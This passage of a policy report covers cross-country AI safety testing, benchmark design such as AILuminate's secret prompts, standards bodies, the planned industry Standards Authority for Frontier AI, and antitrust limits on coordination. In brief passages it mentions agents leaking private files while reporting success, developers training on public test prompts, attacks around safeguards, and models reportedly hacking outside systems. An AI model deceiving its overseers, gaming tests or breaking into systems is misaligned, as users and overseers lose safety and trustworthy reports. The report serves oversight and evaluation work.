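The institutes of Singapore and South Korea later tested how closely their results would agree if they shared almost everything except the software. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new staff or handling a refund. The files the agents needed also contained passwords, health details or other private information. Both institutes used the same models, scoring criteria and automated judge,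 and planned ten runs of every task with each model. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent did the whole job correctly and handled the data safely.

| Tasks and model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's tasks, model A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's tasks, model B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's tasks, model C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's tasks, model A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
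| Korea's tasks, model B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea's tasks, model C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two scores are within five points of each other. The exception is model B on Singapore's tasks, where the scores differ by 23 points, entirely because of whether the model finished the job correctly. It handled the data safely in all of Singapore's runs and 98% of Korea's. The institutes set different limits on the length of runs and simulated the person giving the instructions in different ways, and either difference could have affected the result.

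Similar totals can also hide differences. On Korea's tasks, model C did the job correctly in 65% of the runs that Singapore counted and 50% of those that Korea counted. Singapore had excluded eight of its 60 runs because they exceeded its limit. Counting them as failures would have lowered its figure to 57%, so the exclusions may account for more than half of the gap.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

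Some differences between teams are just chance. Suppose two teams test the same model on 200 prompts each, and one finds a failure rate of 4% and the other 7%. That is 8 failures against 14. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 200 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 200) ≈ 0.023

The gap of 0.03 is about 1.3 standard errors. If both teams' true failure rates were equal, they would see a gap at least this large about 19% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a real difference. With 1,000 prompts each, the standard error falls to about 0.010 and the same gap is about 2.9 standard errors. Teams with equal true rates would see a gap that large only about 0.3% of the time. Each team would need about 900 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 4% and 7%, using the common cutoff of about two standard errors.

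Teams need fewer prompts if they use the same ones and compare the results one by one. Suppose the second team's 14 failures include all 8 of the first team's, so the teams disagree on six prompts, all in the same direction. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time. Sharing prompts as well as failure rates can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed.

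The agent exercise of July 2025 had only 156 tasks for each model and language. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, reported that the better model behaved safely in about 46% of them on average. At that rate, the difference between two languages has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so a difference of less than about 11 points could easily be due to chance. The researchers sensibly relied more on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

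Adding prompts does not fix a faulty test procedure. Singapore's first mathematics score would have stayed near 90% no matter how many problems it had used. Parties should therefore exchange code and a few full transcripts before running a large sample.

### What small developers and poorer countries can afford

Some tests can use less computing power without losing much. In the hacking part of the agent exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office gave the models ten attempts at each task. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five would have been nearly as good. The models also gained almost nothing from budgets above 1 million tokens, although the standard limit was 2.5 million.

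These savings may not apply to stronger models, which can use a larger token budget. The cyber trigger that Anterola and colleagues proposed allows 100 million tokens. One solution is to screen every model with a test that needs little computing power and run the full test only on models that do well. UK AISI reports that the French institute also recommends starting with light tests. The screening test would have to catch nearly every dangerous model. NAAIMES treats it as an open question whether versions that use less computing power count as good practice.

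Computing power is not always the main expense. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects. One study, by Uganda's Sunbird AI, used only about 20 hours of processor time. A South African team with no outside funding used university machines and some rented computing, and depended on volunteers to label the data. All twelve projects ran on temporary resources, such as research grants or free credits from technology companies. These are enough for one good study but not for testing each new model as it appears. A country that wants to use a shared standard needs permanent staff and renewable access to computing more than a single large donation of computing time.

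### Languages and products

Automated scoring makes large tests affordable, but it works less well in some languages. In the multilingual exercise, a language model judged whether responses were acceptable, and people then checked its judgments. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that the judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, they disagreed on 5% or less. The judge often accepted responses that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

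Human ratings put safety in every language within about 10–15% of the English level. The judge's errors in Japanese are large enough to hide a difference of that size or create a false one. Automated judges did even worse with agents. One judge's ratings differed from people's on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another's on 23–41%. Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili had the highest rates of disagreement. NAAIMES recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, which for a shared standard means paying people to do so in every language.

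Translating the questions is difficult too. The institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts for the multilingual exercise, and Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translation was not enough. For example, an English name in a Telugu sentence can change how a model reads the prompt. But the more each country adapts its questions, the harder it is to say that two countries ran the same test. A practical compromise is to keep a core of closely matched questions for comparison and report results from locally written questions separately.

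Chatbots and agents also need different tests. A chatbot can give harmful information, while an agent can send a private file to the wrong person and then report that everything went well. An agent can also fail a safety test without doing any harm. Seah and colleagues' pass rates counted some harmless tasks as failures because the agent could not use its tools. Baek and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring correctness and safety separately. They also recorded how often an agent failed to reach the step at which it could have leaked something, because stopping early can make an unsafe agent look safe.

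### AILuminate and its secret questions

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that had more than 125 members and affiliates in September 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results*, 2025). *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) introduced version 1.0, which covers 12 kinds of hazard. It tests a chatbot's response to a single message, so it does not cover long conversations or agents. MLCommons publishes results for systems in English and French.

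For each language, developers can practise on about 12,000 public prompts, while the official test uses another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps private. This split is a reasonable compromise between openness and resistance to gaming. Publishing every prompt would let anyone repeat and criticise the test, but developers could then train their models on the answers. Outsiders could not judge the quality of the test if all the prompts were secret.

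With two sets, testers can also detect training for the test. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful responses to 1.0% of the public prompts and 1.5% of the private ones. With 12,000 prompts in each set, the gap is about 3.5 standard errors. If the two sets are equally difficult, the developer has probably trained the model on the public prompts, deliberately or not.

Testing a model that runs on its developer's own servers means sending the private questions there, so they may not stay secret. MLCommons would need the developer to agree not to keep them, and would still have to replace them from time to time. In the joint exercises, the institutes instead published their multilingual prompts, including 400 from AILuminate, so that others could reuse them. Publishing the prompts also makes them less useful for testing future models.

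Keeping test questions secret also requires users to trust whoever holds them. According to MLCommons' *AI Safety*, the working group behind the benchmark included OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, and Google, Intel, Meta, NVIDIA and Qualcomm provided the first funding. These companies have the necessary expertise, but several also make models that the benchmark could test. A shared standard should at least let some people without ties to these companies inspect the private questions.

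AILuminate gives a chatbot one of five grades, most of which are defined relative to a reference system. The last column shows what each grade would mean if the reference system gave harmful responses to 2% of prompts.

| Grade | Harmful responses | With a reference rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Above 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | Above 3%, up to 6% |
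| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference | Below 1% |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of responses | Below 0.1% |

If a later version used a safer reference with a rate of 1%, a chatbot at 2% would drop from Good to Fair without having changed. Every grade therefore needs a version and a date. MLCommons could keep old and new grades comparable by running several chatbots on both versions, but each update would then cost more.

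The top grade also requires very accurate scoring. It allows fewer than 12 harmful responses in 12,000. If the automated judge wrongly flagged only 0.5% of safe responses, even a perfectly safe chatbot would appear to give 60 harmful ones. No system had earned the grade when MLCommons reported results from a draft of a related test, which uses prompts designed to get around safeguards. None of the 39 systems in that report did better on the related test than on the ordinary one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that safety fell for every model tested under such attacks. A good grade for ordinary use is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot will behave when someone tries to misuse it.

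MLCommons did not name the systems in the draft results, and it warned that the scoring errors were too high for important decisions. Anonymity makes it easier for companies to take part while a test is still unreliable, but customers can't use anonymous results to choose a safer product. The organization running a standard could begin with anonymous results and set a date for naming the systems. MLCommons also keeps the attacks secret, since publishing them would help attackers.

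### Leaving room for local rules

Countries can use the same test and set different limits on what they accept. One government might allow harmful responses to 2% of AILuminate's prompts and another only 0.5%. A developer could submit the same results to both. The stricter country would do better to set its limit as a percentage than as a grade, because the reference system used for grading can change.

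Setting a stricter pass mark doesn't help when countries disagree about what is harmful. One prompt in the multilingual exercise was meant to test whether models would help violate the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute, which assessed the Cantonese responses under Canadian law, pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016, so a model that refused would have been unhelpful in Canada. Questions like this belong in a local supplement and should not count towards the shared score. A common core is better suited to dangers such as biological weapons, where countries agree more about what a model should refuse.

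### A common reporting form

Parties that cannot yet agree on a test can at least answer the same questions. In February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a voluntary reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Organisations that develop AI use it to explain how they follow the G7's code of conduct, including how they identify risks, protect their systems and deal with incidents. An OECD analysis from September 2025 covered reports from 20 organisations.

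A form like this is cheap, suits organisations of any size and lets them leave out trade secrets. But written answers are hard to compare. "We test our models for misuse before release" could mean 200 prompts or 12,000. A few fixed questions would help, such as which version of a test the company used, how many prompts it ran, how many responses failed and which runs it excluded. The network's members have not agreed on how flexible reporting templates should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

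*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), sets out the Canadian institute's principles for reporting results. According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods and withhold only sensitive details, such as questions about chemical weapons or ways around safeguards. The same approach would suit the Hiroshima framework, because a company can reveal a test's size and date without revealing its questions.

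### Starting at the lowest level

A standard with several levels lets weaker parties join before they can meet the full requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading developers. They range from time-limited audits to continuous checks that should hold up even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme based on AILuminate in February, with support from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm.

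Levels also make results less misleading, because a basic check no longer needs the same label as a thorough one. A small developer can show that it has done some testing, learn from the process and aim for the next level. Each level corresponds to a partial contribution in the games described earlier, and competitors can see who has made it.

However, companies may have little reason to move up. Suppose the lowest level costs a company $1 million and brings in contracts that earn $5 million before that cost. The next level costs $5 million in total and brings in $6 million. The company earns $4 million by staying and only $1 million by moving up, so it stays. If customers stopped accepting the lowest level after two years, moving up would become the better choice. But if the next level cost $7 million, the company would leave the scheme. A deadline therefore works best with help for companies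 that cannot afford the next level.

Participants progressed unevenly in the joint exercises. Kenya's institute began by labelling and analysing responses in Kiswahili. In the agent exercise it contributed ten new fraud tasks and their tools, so its influence on the content grew. But Adan and colleagues found no record that it had run the models in any of the three exercises. They found none for Canada either, so national wealth does not fully explain the difference. The records do not show whether either institute wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the work, which would let newcomers practise the skills that the higher levels require.

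How long a company may stay at the lowest level should depend on what its models can do. A start-up with a weak chatbot could stay there for years without much danger. A developer whose model can break into a corporate network by itself should have to meet a higher level before releasing it, even if the developer has only just joined.

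## Who writes the standards and how they are adopted

Formal standards bodies, regulators, government technical agencies and the AI industry all decide which models need the stricter tests, write the tests and settle disputes about the wording. They differ most in who makes the final decision and how long they take.

| Route | Authors | Who decides | Time taken | How outsiders are heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
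| ISO/IEC, worldwide | Experts sent by national standards bodies | National bodies, one vote each | Usually about three years | Through national committees, or as partner organisations without a vote |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, Europe | Experts sent by European national bodies | National bodies, then the European Commission | May 2023 to a target of late 2026 | Public enquiry; unions and consumer groups attend without a vote |
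| EU code of practice | Independent chairs and vice-chairs | The chairs, then the Commission and member states; each company chooses whether to sign | Just over nine months | Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on drafts |
| NIST, United States | Agency staff | The agency | 18 months for its main AI framework | Public comments, workshops, a consortium |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | A working group from three companies | Not settled | Talks since July 2026; launch planned by early 2027 | Not settled |

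### Formal standards bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, and companies take part by sending experts through these bodies. A standard normally goes through four steps.

1. A member proposes it. The others vote on whether to start, and several of them must offer experts.
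2. The experts write a draft and revise it until no important group still objects strongly on a point of substance. ISO calls this consensus, and it does not require unanimity.
3. The national bodies have twelve weeks to vote. At least two thirds of the votes from participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against.
4. ISO and IEC publish the standard, and companies decide whether to use it.

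The limit on votes against gives a minority more power to block a draft than the two-thirds rule alone does. If 24 participating members vote and nobody else does, 17 votes in favour (71%) satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the seven votes against (29%) exceed the limit, so the draft fails unless at least 18 members vote for it.

The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, including who is responsible and how to assess risks. Auditors can certify companies against it, but it has no pass-or-fail tests for models, so two certified companies could release models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

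In the European Union, a standard can have more legal force. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up a joint AI committee called JTC 21 in 2021. If the Commission accepts one of the committee's standards and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act. To pass, a draft needs 55% of the national bodies' votes, from countries with at least 65% of the population.

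Consumer groups and trade unions can attend but not vote. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, counted 143 committee members in early 2025 and found that more than half worked for companies or consultancies. An expert who gives one day a week for three years spends about 150 working days on the committee, and a large company can spare that time more easily than a consumer group can.

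### Why the European standards are late

JTC 21 works mainly on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, rather than the catastrophic risks of frontier models. But its delays are the best evidence of how well consensus drafting works for AI standards under a deadline.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025. The AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, so companies would have had more than a year to prepare. In April 2025 the two organisations said the work would continue into 2026. That October they adopted emergency measures. Small groups would finish the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its public enquiry could be published without a separate final vote. Even with these measures, they aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026.

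The Commission responded in November 2025 by proposing to postpone the duties themselves. The EU has since moved them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys.

There were several causes. The experts started work before lawmakers agreed on the text of the Act in December 2023. They could not simply copy ISO's documents, because those mostly treat risk as a threat to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and rights. Many of the experts were volunteers with other jobs. Some of the hardest questions weren't technical. An engineer can measure how much more often a hiring system rejects women than men, but that does not settle how large a difference the law should tolerate.

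The timetable was also unrealistic. The Commission allowed 23 months for work that usually takes about 36, and the target of late 2026 extends it to about 42. By this rough estimate, the original deadline accounts for 13 of the 19 months of delay, and unusually slow work for only six. Consensus drafting in Europe therefore ran at close to its normal speed.

That pace is too slow for tests of frontier models. By April 2026, two models had already reached the cyber trigger that Anterola and colleagues proposed. A formal committee that began work on the trigger that month would normally publish it in spring 2029. The formal route is better suited to things that change slowly, such as how to report test results or protect stored model weights. Skipping the final vote saves some months but removes countries' last chance to object to the final wording.

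### A code drafted under a regulator

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models were due to start in August 2025, long before any formal standard could be ready. The Act therefore provided for a code of practice to serve until then. The Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, and admitted nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments.

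They began on 30 September 2024. The chairs published three drafts, in November, December and March, and invited comments on each. They released the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline but in about a quarter of the time an ISO standard takes.

The process was fast largely because it didn't require a vote among the participants. The chairs decided which comments to accept, and the Commission and the member states then judged whether the result was adequate. Model developers had more influence than most participants because they could refuse to sign. They also had their own workshops with the chairs, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained of privileged access. However, a voluntary code would have been of little use if no developer was willing to sign it.

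The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company must define its own levels of risk and explain which it considers acceptable, so the code makes companies' procedures more alike without setting a common threshold.

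Some two dozen companies had signed by the start of August 2025. The main developers chose as follows.

| Company | Decision | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, Cohere | Signed all three chapters | Varied |
| Google | Signed all three chapters | Hoped the code would give Europeans access to good AI tools, but feared it could slow development and expose trade secrets |
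| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | Said the rest would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far |
| Meta | Refused | Said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act |

No leading Chinese developer was on that first list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance by other means. Signing mainly makes compliance easier to demonstrate, so the incentive is smaller for a company with enough lawyers to make its own case.

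xAI's choice supports LaCroix and Mohseni's advice to keep policies separate. If the code had been a single document, xAI's objection to the copyright rules might have cost it a signature on safety. Separate chapters have a drawback, because companies can also pick the ones that cost them least. In this case, the chapter that xAI accepted was the one that matters most for catastrophic risk.

### A government technical agency

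The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes guidance that companies may use or ignore. Its staff publish drafts, collect comments, hold workshops and decide on the final text. NIST began asking for public input on its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2021 and published it in January 2023. Lawmakers have since given the framework some legal weight. Texas, for example, gives companies that substantially follow it a defence under the state's AI law.

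Outsiders can also join a consortium that NIST launched in 2024 to support its AI safety work. NIST published statements from members including the chipmaker AMD and AIandYou, whose chief executive stressed AI's effects on all communities. Members can offer advice and technical help but do not vote on what NIST publishes.

One agency can act faster than dozens of national bodies, but its priorities can change with the government. NIST housed the US AI Safety Institute, founded under President Biden. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. Companies that had planned around the old institute's work could not be sure how much of it would continue.

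The administration continued to pursue voluntary standards. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that officials were negotiating with developers over the release of advanced models. The talks built on an executive order that President Trump issued in June.

### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a new American body to test the most powerful models before release. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of its funding so that it could hire top technical staff and afford the computing power for large-scale tests.

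The proposal followed the example of FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, funded by the industry, that writes rules for its members and can discipline them. However, it depends heavily on government, because federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most of its rules.

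White House officials circulated a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced AI models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The draft did not win enough support within the administration, which had in effect shelved it by the end of the summer.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of later reporting by The Information, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government did more. This was awkward for the three companies, which had wanted federal backing partly because the industry did not agree.

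Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been meeting regularly since July. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that their talks began before Amodei publicly called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

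李's Chinese summary lists its planned tasks:

- support tests by outside parties before a model's release;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- specify how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

Making existing commitments more specific could be the most useful task at first. For example, the Seoul signatories promised to explain what part outsiders play in assessing their risks, but a company can satisfy that with one vague paragraph. SAFA could require the evaluator's name, the number of days the evaluator had with the model, and a list of what the evaluator could not examine. These requirements would need no new threshold and little new science.

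In September, the working group still had several important questions to settle, including whether SAFA would run tests itself. CAISI already tests frontier models, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources for increasingly complex evaluations and wanted to add more. Two testers could catch more problems than one, but they could also give a developer different results, as happened when governments ran the same mathematics test. The developer would then cite the better result, so SAFA and CAISI would need to agree in advance on which one counts.

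Membership was just as unclear. The group did not expect SAFA to cover Meta or most open-weight developers in its first round of assessments. SAFA might cover them later if their models reached a capability threshold that it would set, but it could not make them join without a law like the one behind FINRA. For a weakest-link problem such as bioweapon safeguards, an arrangement that leaves out a capable developer may protect the public very little.

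SAFA's enforcement powers were also undefined, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The choice of leaders could affect how much outsiders trust it. The working group discussed possible leaders from both parties' administrations, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, Biden's former science adviser. It also considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as scientific adviser. Barnes would bring rare experience, but METR evaluates the same companies and might want SAFA's certification as an auditor, so she would have to stay out of some decisions. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

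The heads of Meta and Nvidia had opposed a new federal body, but at the end of September both companies signed the White House's voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", along with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan that focuses on independent audits and internal controls and keeps the US's self-regulatory approach. Because six companies have now promised audits, SAFA's plan to certify auditors has a larger potential market, but the accord does not oblige any of them to use a SAFA-approved auditor.

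The Frontier Model Forum is a cautionary precedent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to work on safety and best practices, and set up a safety fund of more than $10 million. Someone involved in the Forum's work warned that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to answer public worries without solving the problem. SAFA would have to do something the Forum does not, such as publishing a test result that one of its founders disliked.

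### Control by the leading companies

On 13 September, before the plan had a name, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but says "the dispute is over who writes them". His support for guardrails is more credible because Cohere signed both the Seoul commitments and the whole EU code, but Cohere also competes with the labs he criticised.

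Part of the fear is that compliance would take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A testing programme that costs $5 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. 财联社's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), a Chinese news report on SAFA, cites analysts who warned that new compliance costs could be another barrier for small laboratories. It also cites an OECD warning that high fixed costs and scarce computing power already make it hard to enter the AI market.

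A rule that applied only above a high capability threshold would exempt most small companies, but not open-weight developers whose models reach the threshold. For those developers, the wording of a standard may matter more than the cost of tests. If a standard requires a classifier that screens every answer, a company that runs its model on its own servers can comply, but an open-weight developer cannot. If the standard instead required that a skilled attacker be unable to get dangerous help from the model within 100 hours of trying, an open-weight developer could try to meet it by removing dangerous material from the training data.

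This second wording is fairer, but some open-weight models would still fail because attackers can retrain a downloaded model and its developer can't recall it. A safety standard that ignored this difference to treat everyone alike would be a poor one. Open-weight developers have a legitimate complaint when a rule prescribes their competitors' method, but not when their model fails a fair test of the danger.

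Supporters of an industry-led body argue that only the leading laboratories know enough to write usable tests. These laboratories see the newest capabilities months before anyone else, their staff know which safeguards fail in practice, and they hold the records of their own incidents. The formal European process shows what can happen when a committee has to write requirements for a technology that is still changing.

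The argument is convincing about the information labs hold, but much less so about whether they should write the standards. Government institutes designed and ran the joint tests described earlier, and found errors in their own methods by comparing transcripts. METR and other evaluators also build tests without training frontier models. The main thing outsiders lack is access to unreleased models, internal data and computing power, which the labs can provide without having the final say over the pass mark.

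The labs have the strongest conflict of interest over the pass mark. A lab that knows its next model will probably succeed in 8% of simulated attacks has a reason to argue for a limit of 10%, whatever the evidence supports. Its engineers should therefore help design the simulation and explain how a model might cheat, but people who don't work for any lab should set the limit.

Voting rules can determine whether that separation is real. Suppose SAFA had a board of nine, with three members from the founding companies and six from outside, and changed its standards by a two-thirds vote. The outsiders could pass a stricter test if they all agreed. Under a three-quarters rule, they would need a seventh vote, so the founding companies' members could block any change by voting together. FINRA's rules require its board to have more public members than industry members, which would be a reasonable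 minimum for SAFA.

Commercial interests can capture a vote on standards, as happened in the US electrical industry. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many local governments adopt as law. In 1980 it considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies won even though the meeting was open to outsiders and followed the association's rules. A maker of plastic pipes sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube* that the steel producer behind the campaign could be liable under antitrust law.

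### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a joint technical standard against its harm to competition, because standards often help customers. They are much more hostile to agreements that fix prices or limit output, so SAFA's antitrust risk varies by task.

| Joint activity | Main concern |
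|---|---|
| Publish a test that anyone may use | Small if its authors choose it on technical grounds and use is optional |
| Certify auditors or models | Members could shut out rivals by refusing certification unfairly |
| Exchange plans for training or release | Companies learn how hard they need to compete |
| Agree to delay models above a threshold | Customers get fewer or weaker products than competition would have given them |

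A good motive may not make the agreements at the bottom of the table legal. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended a rule against competing on price before the Supreme Court, arguing that competition would produce cheap, unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already chosen competition, and a private group could not decide that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could argue that a pause is different if it responds to a measured danger and ends once they have fixed it, but a court would have to accept that distinction.

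On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of a subscription. The complaint relies largely on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed. It also cites the July statement by employees of leading labs.

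The plaintiffs object to private agreements between rivals, but not to a company that slows down on its own or to companies that ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The law makes roughly the same distinction.

The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement looks thin. Courts require more than similar behaviour, and executives who praise an idea on social media have not necessarily promised each other anything. Regular private meetings about a standards body could interest the plaintiffs more, even if the participants discussed only tests. Whatever its merits, the lawsuit gives the companies' lawyers a reason to keep discussions vague, but a useful standard needs exact commitments.

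The companies disagree about how much protection they need. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before beginning. Both could be right, because writing a test together needs much less protection than agreeing on a pause. Congress may not grant a waiver. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

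Guidance from regulators would be easier to get than a new law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, but the Biden administration withdrew them at the end of its term. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) reports that officials called the guidelines no longer reliable, partly because they did not reflect decades of later court decisions. On 23 February 2026, the two agencies asked the public what should replace them.

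Several replies raised AI safety. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which generally favours less regulation, asked for clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. A safe harbour describes conduct that the agencies promise not to challenge. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, wanted guidance that covers standards and coordinating safety tests. Lawfare also quotes Anthropic as saying that more clarity would help determine whether and how labs can work together on safety standards.

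The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds many start-ups, was more wary. Its *a16z Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026) argues that sharing future plans for prices, output or innovation should "remain highly suspect". Any agreement to delay models would require such information, since companies can hardly coordinate a pause without saying what they had planned to release. A safe harbour that followed this advice could protect most of SAFA's planned work but not the slowdown that Hassabis wanted its federal version to coordinate.

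Several of the former enforcers in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* called for the return of antitrust safe harbours in general, not just for AI, because lawyers can advise clients more easily when the limits are clear. Companies can learn from guidance what the agencies will do, but guidance does not bind the courts or stop subscribers from suing.

A 2004 statute gives standards organisations some protection from private lawsuits. An organisation that notifies the government of its work faces only actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages, for activities the notice covers. To qualify, it must follow principles that include openness, balanced interests, consensus and a right of appeal. The statute does not protect the companies that take part. An authority run by three rivals might not count as balanced, so the founders have a legal as well as a political reason to share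 control.

Active federal oversight could protect them further. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions were immune from an antitrust claim because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. A similar argument could apply to a version of SAFA that Congress had authorised and a federal agency supervised. An executive order alone would offer weaker protection, since a president cannot suspend antitrust law. The three companies gained speed when they decided to proceed without the government, but they lost their best chance of making a joint delay both binding on their rivals and safe from lawsuits.

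## Checking compliance and acting on breaches

Someone has to check whether companies follow a standard and respond when they do not, no matter who wrote it. Suppose every developer must keep a bioweapon classifier running on its strongest public models. Enforcing this rule takes six steps.

| Step | In the classifier example | If the step is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The company keeps logs of when the classifier was on | Nobody can tell a breach from a rumour |
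| Access | An outsider can read the logs and test the model | The outsider sees only what the company chooses to show |
| Independent judgement | Someone with no stake in the answer decides whether a two-hour outage is a breach | The company can excuse itself |
| Publication | Customers, competitors and officials learn the result | Competitors can't respond to a real breach and may suspect an imaginary one |
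| Penalty | The company loses money, customers or permission to release models | The company can treat the finding as advice |
| Appeal | The company can challenge a mistaken finding | Honest companies risk punishment, so they share less and avoid joining |

Evidence often exists long before anyone outside the company sees it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in late September The New York Times revealed, partly from company emails, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public learned of the warnings about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, too late for outsiders to act on them.

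### When cheating stops paying

Let *g* be what a developer gains by breaking a rule, *q* the chance that it has to pay a penalty for doing so, and *F* the size of the penalty. A developer that cares only about money will comply if

*q* × *F* > *g*

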